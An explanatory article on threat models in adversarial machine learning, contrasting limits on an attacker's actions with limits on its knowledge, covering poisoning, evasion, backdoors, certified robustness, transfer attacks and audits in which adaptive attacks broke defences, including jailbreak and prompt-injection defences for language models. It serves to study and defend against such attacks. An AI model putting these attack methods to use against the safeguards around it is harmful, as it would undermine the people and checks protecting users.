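# Limiting What an Attacker Can Do, Rather Than What It Knows, in Machine Learning Security

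## What does it mean to limit an attacker's actions rather than its knowledge?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems all face people who profit from their mistakes. No defence stops an attacker who can do anything, so anyone who calls such a system secure has to specify the attacker. One way is to limit what the attacker knows, for instance by assuming it has never seen a spam filter's code. Another is to limit what it can do, for instance by assuming it can insert at most fifty messages into the million from which the filter learns. Researchers who limit actions usually assume the attacker knows everything about the system, and then try to prove that these limits also limit the damage.

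### Tampering with training data and with inputs

Machine learning has two stages. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model's answers fit a collection of examples. Each example usually pairs an input with the correct answer, called its label. For instance, an email might have the label "spam" or "legitimate". After training, people use the model on new inputs. Researchers call this stage test time or deployment, and they call the model's answers predictions.

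*Poisoning* is tampering with the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of the field, lists inserting, editing and removing examples as ways of doing this. In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters or chooses a test input so that the model errs on it. Spammers have long used evasion. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how they misspell words that would give a message away and add words from legitimate mail, and how in 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached image, which text-only filters could not read.

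A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a pattern on a stop sign could make the model read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

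### The three parts of a threat model

A *threat model* describes the attacker against which a security claim holds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against evasion, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. A malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing when it flags a harmless one. The attacker's knowledge can range from complete to almost none. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. In a *black-box* attack, it knows only what it can learn by submitting inputs and reading outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, based on an old argument against relying on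 secrecy.

A useful test of a defence must limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker without limits could flip bits in the stored model, break the software that prepares the data, or change a picture so much that it no longer shows the same thing. No defence against small changes to inputs could withstand that, and its failure wouldn't show how well it handles small changes.

Limiting the attacker's actions also makes claims about a defence testable. Suppose the designers of a defence say that it withstands any change to an image whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels) is at most 1.5. Finding a damaging change of length 1.4 would refute this claim. Finding one of length 3 would not, though it might show that the defence is of little practical use. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds the condition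 that the restrictions should still leave the attacker able to do damage, because otherwise no defence is needed.

Researchers draw the line between an attacker's knowledge and its capabilities in different places. Papernot and colleagues define a threat model by the "actions and information" available to the attacker and count both as capabilities, so an insider who can read the model is more capable than an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) restricts capabilities to what the attacker can alter, not what it knows or observes. *SoK* (2026), a recent survey of attackers who work together, describes each attacker by seven sets, including separate ones for knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. An *action limit* bounds capability in the narrow sense of what the attacker can alter.

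### Six capabilities and three levels of knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have against predictive systems, which mostly classify things or estimate numbers. The last column below is an addition to their list.

| Capability | What the attacker does | Does it write to data? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserts or modifies some of the training examples | Yes, to training data |
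| Testing data control | Alters inputs to the deployed model | Yes, to test inputs |
| Label limit | Poisons examples without control over their labels | It narrows a power to write |
| Model control | Changes the model's parameters | No, it writes to the model |
| Source code control | Changes the learning program or the libraries it uses | No, it writes to the software |
| Query access | Submits inputs and reads the predictions | No |

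The label limit is the only item on the list that restricts the attacker instead of giving it a power. It defines *clean-label poisoning*, in which every added example carries its correct label. Limits on data don't restrict model control or source code control. For example, a bound on the number of poisoned examples does little to restrict an attacker who can rewrite the program that reads them.

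For generative systems such as chatbots, the same taxonomy has a shorter list of four attacker capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access are also on the longer list. The new one is resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

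White-box, the highest of the three levels of knowledge, assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the settings of the training procedure. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a test against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

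Query access involves both action and knowledge. Submitting an input is an action, but it changes nothing except what the attacker knows, and it can teach the attacker a lot. The attacker can send chosen inputs, record the answers, train a substitute model on them, and then look for inputs that fool the substitute, since these often fool the original too. Other methods search directly, some using only the final label, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A cap on queries therefore works as a limit on knowledge, even though it restricts an action, because it slows the attacker's learning without narrowing the range of inputs the attacker may eventually submit.

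This changes if the system keeps learning from the inputs it receives. Each query is then also a training example, and Papernot and colleagues warn that an attacker can use queries to shift the model gradually. With a chatbot, too, the attacker's prompt is often the attack itself, not just a way to gather information about the model.

### Action limits as sets

A defender can state a limit on an attacker's actions exactly by defining the set of all datasets the attacker could put in place of the clean training data. If D is the clean data, this set is written T(D). The notation comes from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which defines two such sets. In the first, the attacker adds or removes up to n examples, with no restriction on what the added ones contain. In the second, it alters up to n existing examples, moving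 each input by at most a distance ε and each label by at most a distance ν. The number n, or n as a fraction of the dataset's size, is called the *corruption budget*.

For test inputs, let B(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker may put in the place of x. This is the *perturbation set*. Carlini and colleagues give the usual choice:

B(x) = all x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

If the defender measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε at once. Other tasks need a different B(x). For malware, it contains programs with the same malicious behaviour, however different they look, since the attacker can freely rewrite the rest. Biggio and Roli mention malware detectors for which the attacker can add instructions but not remove them, and image attacks that may repaint an object but not its background.

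A guarantee applies to every element of the set. Here f is the trained model, f_D′ is the model trained on D′, and y is the correct answer on x.

- Against poisoning: for every D′ in T(D), f_D′(x) = y.
- Against evasion: for every x′ in B(x), f(x′) = y.
- Against a backdoor, where the attacker writes to both: for every D′ in T(D) and every x′ in B(x), f_D′(x′) = y.

A proof of such a statement is a *certificate*. A certificate can guarantee properties other than a correct answer. For models that predict numbers, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) certifies that a prediction stays between two bounds chosen by the user. Running attacks against the system cannot replace the proof, because the search can miss a harmful element.

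### Why knowledge drops out

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. From the set of permitted modifications, the attacker picks the D′ that maximises A(D′, θ), where A measures success and θ represents what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The set does not depend on θ, so knowing more helps the attacker choose among the permitted modifications but does not add to them.

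Whatever the attacker knows and however it reasons, it produces some dataset D′, and the action limit ensures that D′ is in T(D). The guarantee holds for every element of T(D), so it holds for D′. This argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knew, so it applies equally to an attacker who has read the source code, holds a copy of the training data, or designed the attack around the defence. This is why Sosnin and colleagues, who note that threat models typically specify the attacker's knowledge, assume the attacker knows everything, including the initial parameters and the order in which training visits the examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learner and of their method.

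The argument requires the system to be deterministic, meaning that the same data always yields the same model and the same input always yields the same prediction. The same issue arises in the theory of algorithms, when an opponent chooses each input after seeing the algorithm's earlier outputs. *Rounding Dynamic Matchings Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2019) describes robustness to such an opponent as the main advantage of deterministic algorithms over randomised ones. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (2026) explains that deterministic algorithms are robust because they must already be correct on every fixed sequence of inputs, and the opponent can only produce one of those sequences. A randomised system may guarantee only that it will probably be right on any input fixed in advance, so an attacker who learns the random choices may then find an input on which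 they fail.

For the limit to be on actions, learning more must also not let the attacker do more. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace the content they serve. An attacker who reads the list learns which domains to look for. A defender who sets n therefore has to count every example that a fully informed attacker could reach, because otherwise the limit still depends on what the attacker knows.

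Knowledge is still useful to the attacker. Suppose a malware author pads a program with code that never runs, but the detector judges programs by their behavior when run. Biggio and Roli observe that the padding has no effect. An author who knew which features the detector uses would have tried something else. Knowledge also helps the attacker find any elements of the set for which a guarantee fails.

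### The median and the mean

In a simple example, the dataset D is 101 numbers, and "training" means computing their median, which is the 51st number in sorted order. The attacker may change up to five of the numbers to any values. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) writes this kind of limit as the collection of samples that result from replacing at most m entries with arbitrary real numbers, so T(D) is that collection with m = 5. The collection is infinite, so nobody could check its elements one by one.

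We can instead bound the median by counting. At least 56 of the original numbers are no larger than the 56th smallest. The attacker can replace at most five of these, so at least 51 remain. Since the median of 101 numbers is the 51st smallest, it cannot exceed the original 56th. Counting from the other end shows that it cannot fall below the original 46th. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove the general rule that if k out of N numbers (N odd), including the median, are at or below some threshold, the median stays there as long as the attacker replaces no more than k − (N + 1)/2 of the numbers. Here k is 56 and N is 101, so the limit is 56 − 51 = 5.

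The numbers 1 to 101 in shuffled order, whose median is 51, show the effect of changing what the attacker knows. An attacker who can see the numbers overwrites 1 to 5 with a million each, which raises the median to 56. An attacker who cannot see them overwrites five at random with the same value. Roughly half of those will have been small numbers, so the median most often ends at 53 or 54, two or three places lower than if the attacker had seen the data. But about 4 per cent of the time, all five come from the lowest 55 numbers and the blind attacker also reaches 56. Neither attacker can raise the median any further.

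The guarantee is about ranks, so its usefulness depends on the data. If the original 56th value were 9,000 instead of 56, the proof would still hold, but the range would be useless for most purposes.

The mean is not confined to any range. Replacing 1 to 5 with a million each moves it from 51 to about 49,556, and larger replacements move it further, without limit. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that changing a single number is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far. Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, which is roughly the fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean and 50 per cent for the median. Hiding the numbers would not have protected the mean, because an attacker who cannot see them can move it as far as one who can.

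The budget also needs a stated unit. A replacement removes one number and adds another, and Hammoudeh and Lowd show that the median tolerates about twice as many single additions or removals as replacements. In this example, the attacker could make ten additions or removals, and the median would still not pass the original 56th value.

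## Why not rely on keeping the system secret?

In the median example, an attacker who could not see the numbers usually moved the result two or three places less than one who could. Hiding things from an attacker can help, and few companies publish the code of their spam filters. The trouble comes when a security claim depends on the hiding. The argument against such claims runs as follows:

1. A defender cannot observe what an attacker knows.
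2. An attacker can gain knowledge without the defender's consent.
3. Nobody can make an attacker forget.
4. Therefore a guarantee that holds only while the attacker is ignorant can lapse without the defender noticing.

Suppose a company calls its malware detector secure because nobody outside has a copy, and then a departing engineer takes one. The detector still scores the same on every test, but the claim is now false. Papernot (2018) notes in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that an insider can leak a model, or someone with access to a device that runs it can reverse-engineer the device's software. A careful company might catch the engineer, but it would have a hard time catching a stranger who reverse-engineers a device at home.

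A limit on the attacker's actions can also fail unnoticed, if the attacker alters more examples than the defender allowed for. But the defender holds the altered data, so it can inspect the data and control who can write to it. Both may be difficult, whereas the defender has no way to inspect what an attacker knows.

Attackers don't forget what they learn, but a defender can change the secret so that what they learned is no longer true. A stolen password is useless once its owner has picked a new one. The argument against relying on secrecy therefore doesn't rule out secrets that can be changed.

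### Which secrets are acceptable

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883, and they call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity". Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model.

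A defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, generally on two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace, meaning an efficient algorithm can generate a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be impossible to extract, meaning an attacker learns nothing about it by querying the system.

An encryption key meets both conditions. The design of the cipher is public, but the key is a short random string, and its owner can quickly generate another. Randomness that a defence draws afresh for each input also qualifies, as long as the security claim covers attackers who know the distribution it comes from. Knowing one draw doesn't help an attacker predict the next. The defence can still be weak, even though future draws stay secret. If one draw in a hundred lets a malicious input through, an attacker who can submit that input a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding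 at least once.

Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defence adds to the model's output. Suppose an attacker who knows the model calculates that an input should score (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) across three classes, but the system returns (2.3, 0.1, −0.8). Subtracting the expected scores from the returned ones gives the hidden vector, (0.3, −0.4, 0.2), which the attacker can use to correct every later answer. The defender can easily replace the vector, but a single query reveals the new one too.

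Most black-box security claims rely on keeping a trained model's parameters secret. If the parameters leak, replacing them means training the model again, which is expensive for a large model and may not help, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Even if the parameters stay secret, queries reveal a lot about how the model behaves, which is mostly what an attacker wants to know.

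### How outsiders learn about a hidden model

A white-box attacker usually uses the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error grows as each pixel of an image changes. The attacker can then nudge all the pixels at once in the direction that increases the error most. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, but an attacker who lacks them can carry out a *transfer attack* by computing the gradient on a substitute model and submitting the resulting image to the real target. Papernot explains that this works because different models share a large part of their errors. The attacker may use a public model for the same task as the substitute, or train one on the target's answers, as described earlier. Researchers call the second method *model extraction*.

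Lucas Fenaux and Florian Kerschbaum compared these routes in a 2024 survey, also titled *SoK*. They sorted recent attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows and collected the success rates the attacks' designers reported. The figures below are for undefended models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| What the attacker has | Attacked images that the model misclassifies |
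|---|---|
| Substitute models only | 19 to 93 per cent, depending on the attack |
| The label the target returns for each query | 99 per cent |
| The scores the target returns for each query | 99 per cent |
| The target's parameters | 96 to 100 per cent |

The models with a reported baseline already misclassify about a quarter of unaltered photographs. Attacks that could only query the model did about as much damage as attacks that used its parameters. Transfer attacks were less reliable, and the success rate of one ranged from 45 to 90 per cent depending on the target. These are rough comparisons, since the attacks altered the images by different amounts and in different ways.

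Most of the transfer attackers in this survey had the target's training data and knew its training procedure. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that such information can largely make up for not having the model, so a defender who relies on secrecy would have to hide the data and the procedure as well. Their evidence covers only undefended models, because none of the transfer attacks they studied had been tried on defended ones.

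Ordinary people try to learn hidden models too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign to reverse-engineer the secret formula behind SCHUFA, a German credit score. Members of the public donated their own records to the campaign's website.

### What happened when attackers studied the defence

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Defences against evasion have a long record of surviving older attacks and then failing against adaptive ones. Gradient masking is the standard example. It makes a model's gradients useless for finding damaging changes to an input, so attacks that follow the gradient fail. An attacker who knows about the masking can compute the changes on a substitute model instead, and Papernot shows a case where this works better than attacking the masked model directly. Masking hides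 the harmful elements of the perturbation set without removing any, so, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the failure of gradient-following attacks doesn't mean there are fewer damaging inputs.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed security against white-box attackers. It broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set on an attacker's actions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen defences it covered, even though their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

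The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports on twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

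These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the 2018 audit left out defences that came with proofs and Tramèr's group chose its thirteen for teaching purposes. The audits do show that a test by someone who hasn't studied a defence is weak evidence of how it will hold up against someone who has. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against such an attacker to show that some failed even then, and they now discourage others from citing that work to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

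### The case for assuming a less informed attacker

An audit by experts can't show how often criminals go to the same trouble. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that they seldom do, and that many security practitioners have sensibly given defences against such attacks a low priority. The group, which includes industry researchers, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any of them involved gradients.

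Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, so human experts had to review them. The great majority of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, suggests why querying a system might not help an attacker much. It has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate. A spammer may get no usable feedback, and may not even know that a learned model was involved. The researchers call such systems invisible to their attackers.

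Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker picks the method that takes the least money and effort, and that a defender with a limited budget should deal with the most likely attacks first. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector showed that this leaves out time and expertise. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars. They conclude that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, since such attackers are more common.

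Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't access these models' gradients, and the systems aren't designed for them to query. The paper considers most defences against gradient attacks in this setting too little benefit for the resources they take. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and objects that some wouldn't have served a real attacker's goals and that academics carried out others without malice.

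This evidence supports putting less effort into defending against exotic attacks, but it supports secrecy less than it may seem to. Old phishing tricks work without any knowledge of the model, so hiding the model doesn't stop them. And if attackers choose the easiest method, sophisticated attacks may be rare only because the easy ones still work. A sophisticated attack may also not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) grants that real attackers may never compute them, but assumes that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove the answer to the question in their title, and it is hard to prove that such attacks don't happen when a victim might not recognise one.

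*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 75.5 per cent said that outsiders had no access to their model. Outsiders had both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which white-box evasion requires, in only 4.1 per cent of cases. They could submit inputs, with or without access to the model, in 34.6 per cent.

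The survey also found that companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 16 per cent permitted fewer than 100, and another 16 per cent set no limit. Only 5 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven published black-box attacks require. Many of these attacks therefore assume more queries than a typical company allows, though a sizeable minority of companies have no query limit to stop them.

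These answers cover the access that companies intend to give. The survey warns that the real exposure may be larger, and the figures would not include a leaked or extracted model. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) also said that they start from a third party's model and train it further on their own data. If that starting model is public, an attacker can download it too and use it as a promising substitute in a transfer attack.

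#### What a defender gains from the assumption

Assuming a weaker attacker can let the defender preserve much more of the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The usual defence against white-box evasion is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. This makes the model noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this loss by preparing only for transfer attacks from public models. It assumes an attacker who can download every public model for the task and submit altered images, but can't train a model or make the long series of queries that other black-box attacks need. The attacker's actions are also limited in that each image may change only by a bounded amount.

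PubDef's training follows from this threat model. The designers pick three or four public models that were themselves trained in different ways. At each step of training they usually draw one of these models and one known attack at random, use the pair to produce altered images, and train the new model on both the altered and the original images. They then test it against 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, and report its accuracy against the most damaging combination. This gives the following percentages of correct answers on ImageNet:

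| Model | Ordinary images | Under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Out of 1,000 ordinary photographs, the undefended model misclassifies 196, PubDef 214 and the adversarially trained model 370. Most inputs to a deployed classifier are ordinary, so PubDef avoids many of the errors that adversarial training adds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, PubDef is only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the undefended model on ordinary images, while the adversarially trained model is 11 points less accurate.

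PubDef beats adversarial training in both columns, so only an attacker who knows more than the threat model allows could reverse the ranking. The premises at the start of this section fully apply to that attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues describe PubDef as a pragmatic defence that doesn't suit every situation. They follow Kerckhoffs in assuming that the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and they also assume that it picks the best attack available. The trained model and its training data still have to stay secret.

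PubDef also needs some other defence to stop attackers from querying the model at length. One option is to monitor queries. An attacker searching for a damaging input has to submit many slightly different versions of the same one, and a system that stores past queries can reject new ones that are too similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) says that two such systems, Blacklight and PIHA, were remarkably successful against the best black-box attacks of the time, but finds that this kind of defence is not yet secure. Even without monitoring, though, attacks on real services may be harder than the literature suggests. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers have reported success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, and argues that common experimental mistakes inflate such results. Its own attacks on commercial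 cloud services were less effective.

### When secrecy hurts the defender

Hiding the system can do harm, although in the cases so far it has at worst been useless. Ghalme and colleagues show this in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their own features and get a better decision. Their running example is a bank that decides on loans.

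Suppose applicants with a score of 50 or more will repay and those below 50 won't, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, for instance by opening another credit card, without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this sets the cutoff at 60. If the cutoff is public, everyone between 50 and 59 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan. Those below 50 can't reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

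Now the bank hides the bar, and applicants guess that it is 57, which is three points too low. Those between 50 and 56 raise their scores to 57, while those between 57 and 59 see no need to raise theirs. The bank rejects them all, although every one of them would have repaid. If applicants guess 63 instead, those between 50 and 52 give up because they think the bar is out of reach, and the bank loses them as customers.

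Ghalme and colleagues call this loss the *price of opacity*. Let f be the bank's classifier and g the applicants' guess at it, and let err(f, g) be the share of applicants whom f judges wrongly when they adapt to g. Then

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

The second term is the bank's error when f is public. If the price is positive, the bank would do better to publish f. Let E be the group of applicants whose decision changes when the bank hides f, and let P(E) be their share of all applicants. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the open classifier would give everyone in E a loan and the hidden one rejects them all. Some of those rejections correct the open classifier's mistakes, but the share of applicants corrected can't exceed its error, err(f, f). The rest turn right decisions into wrong ones. The price is therefore at least P(E) − 2 err(f, f), so it is positive whenever P(E) is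 more than twice the open classifier's error.

They also measured how much secrecy increased a classifier's error, using 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The classifier was built for applicants who know it and adapt to it, but each simulated applicant had to guess it from a number of past decisions. Hiding the classifier raised its error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, the hidden classifier wrongly rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known how it worked.

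Hiding the classifier can also help the bank. In this model, secrecy only turns approvals into rejections, so the bank benefits when most of the people it newly rejects would not have repaid. The calculations also assume that the bank chooses its classifier as if applicants knew it exactly, but a bank that could predict their guesses could allow for them. Most importantly, the loss comes from honest applicants who adapt to a wrong guess about the classifier and are rejected. If only dishonest applicants adapt, which is closer to what a malware detector faces, the same reasoning implies that secrecy does no harm and may help.

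## How much does extra knowledge help an attacker whose actions are limited?

A certificate that covers every permitted dataset holds no matter what the attacker knows. Many guarantees in learning theory are weaker because they hold only for most random training samples, or on average over test inputs. An attacker who knows which sample or input was drawn can target the cases where the guarantee fails.

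A defender might hope to hide its training sample, its random numbers, the test input the model will face, and the model's state partway through training. Theorists can reveal any of these to an attacker without changing what the attacker may alter, then measure how much more damage the attacker does.

### Seeing the training sample

Suppose a defender draws n examples independently from a distribution D. A *sample-adaptive* attacker sees the examples and then alters up to a fraction η of them. A *sample-oblivious* attacker must act before the draw, by replacing D with a distribution D′ that differs from D in at most a fraction η of its probability. The defender then draws from D′ instead. Both attackers know D and the defender's algorithm, so both can tailor an attack to the defence, but only the sample-adaptive attacker knows which examples were drawn.

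In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) give an example in which extra knowledge matters a great deal. An algorithm tosses a fair coin, say, 10,000 times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Without an attacker, it accepts about 1 per cent of the time. A sample-oblivious attacker with a budget of 1 per cent can make the coin land heads 51 per cent of the time, but the algorithm still accepts about 1 per cent of the time. A sample-adaptive attacker counts the heads and changes at most 50 tosses to reach a multiple of 100, so the algorithm always accepts.

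The defender can fix this by *subsampling*. It tosses the coin a million times, lets the attacker alter 1 per cent of the tosses, and then runs the algorithm on 10,000 tosses picked at random from the full million. The attacker can set the total number of heads but not the number in the subsample, so the algorithm goes back to accepting about 1 per cent of the time.

Blanc and Lange's group proved that the two attackers are equivalent when the attacker can only add examples, and also when the algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages, as "statistical query" algorithms do. For these algorithms, the equivalence holds even without subsampling. The group conjectured that subsampling works for every algorithm and every reasonable limit on the attacker. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

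### The equivalence theorem

The theorem defines the attacker's limit with a cost function ρ(x, y), which assigns a cost to changing example x into y. The cost is zero if the example is unchanged and infinite if the change is forbidden. The sample-adaptive attacker can change the sample into any other sample if the average cost per example is at most 1. The sample-oblivious attacker can change the distribution D into any D′ if the average cost over the whole distribution is at most 1. Setting the cost of every change to 1/η gives the two attackers described above. Other cost functions describe attackers who can only flip labels or only delete examples.

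Let k be the largest number of outcomes the attacker can choose between for a single example, counting "leave it alone" as one. The theorem requires k to be finite and at least 2. Take any algorithm A that uses n examples, and any ε above zero. Let A′ be the algorithm that collects

m = O(n⁴ (ln k)² / ε⁴)

examples and runs A on n of them, picked uniformly at random without replacement. Now choose any distribution D and any yes-or-no test of the output, such as "is this estimate within 5 per cent of the truth?" The highest chance of a "yes" that the sample-oblivious attacker can bring about against A, and the highest that the sample-adaptive attacker can bring about against A′, differ by at most ε. The same is true of the lowest chances. If A is accurate at least 95 per cent of the time against the first attacker, A′ is accurate at least 95 per cent of the time, minus ε, against the second.

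The sample-adaptive attacker sees all m examples but must not know which n the defender will use. If n is 1,000 and m is a million, a budget of 1 per cent allows 10,000 alterations, so an attacker who knew the subsample could alter all of it. The defender therefore has to pick the subsample after the attacker has finished, or keep the choice secret until then. The choice is much easier to keep secret than a dataset, because the defender can draw a new subsample at any time.

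To prove the theorem, Blanc and Valiant show that a sample-oblivious attacker, which hasn't seen the data, can imitate one that has if it can make random choices. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses, the attacker may alter half of them, and the algorithm uses a subsample of two. An attacker who sees the tosses can change whichever side came up less often, making the whole sample heads half the time and tails the other half. The subsample is then always two heads or two tails. No single biased coin can produce this mix, because a coin that sometimes gives two heads and sometimes two tails will also sometimes give one of each. But a sample-oblivious attacker can flip a coin in advance to decide between all heads and all tails, which gives the algorithm the same distribution of subsamples. One of those two choices must do at least as much damage as their average, so the attacker can pick that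 one instead of flipping.

The examples in a poisoned sample may depend on each other in complicated ways, because the attacker chose them together. The proof reveals a small random part of the sample and shows that the remaining examples then look almost independent to anyone who sees only n of them. It also shows that the distribution they seem to come from is, on average, close to one that the sample-oblivious attacker could have chosen. Both steps need m to be much larger than n.

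### What "up to polynomial factors" concedes

Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data gives little more robustness than public data. The polynomial increase in data can be enormous, though theorists often treat such increases as acceptable. For an attacker who can only delete examples, k is 2. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 quadrillion examples, ignoring the unstated constant. If the attacker can replace an example with anything, k is the number of possible examples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the result is about 600,000 times larger than for deletion.

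The fourth power may be more than the defender needs, but some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this for the task of estimating the size of an unknown set of numbers between 1 and M from random draws, where each draw is equally likely to be any member of the set. One method is to count matching pairs among the draws. If M is a million, 5,000 draws from the full range contain about 12 matching pairs, while 5,000 draws from a set half as large contain about 25. An attacker who sees the draws and may delete 1 per cent of them can remove 50, which is enough to break up every pair. An attacker who must choose in advance which 1 per cent of the numbers to delete hardly affects the count. Blanc and Valiant prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the defender needs about √M draws against the attacker who chooses in advance and about M against the one who sees the draws.

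Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a standard statistical problem. Each example is a list of d measurements with independent normal noise. The defender must decide whether the true means are all zero or lie at a distance of at least α from zero, while the attacker controls a fraction η of the examples. The last column below evaluates the formulas without their constants and logarithms, for d = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

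| Attacker | Examples the defender needs | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | √d/α² | 100,000 |
| Sample-oblivious | the largest of √d/α², dη³/α⁴ and min(d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α²) | 215,000 |
| Sample-adaptive | the larger of √d/α² and dη²/α⁴ | 1,000,000 |

The gap comes from the sample-adaptive attacker's knowledge, not from its ability to choose which genuine examples to overwrite. Canonne and colleagues checked this by considering an attacker who sees the sample but can only add to it, and found that the defender needs just as many examples as against one who can overwrite. They suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence.

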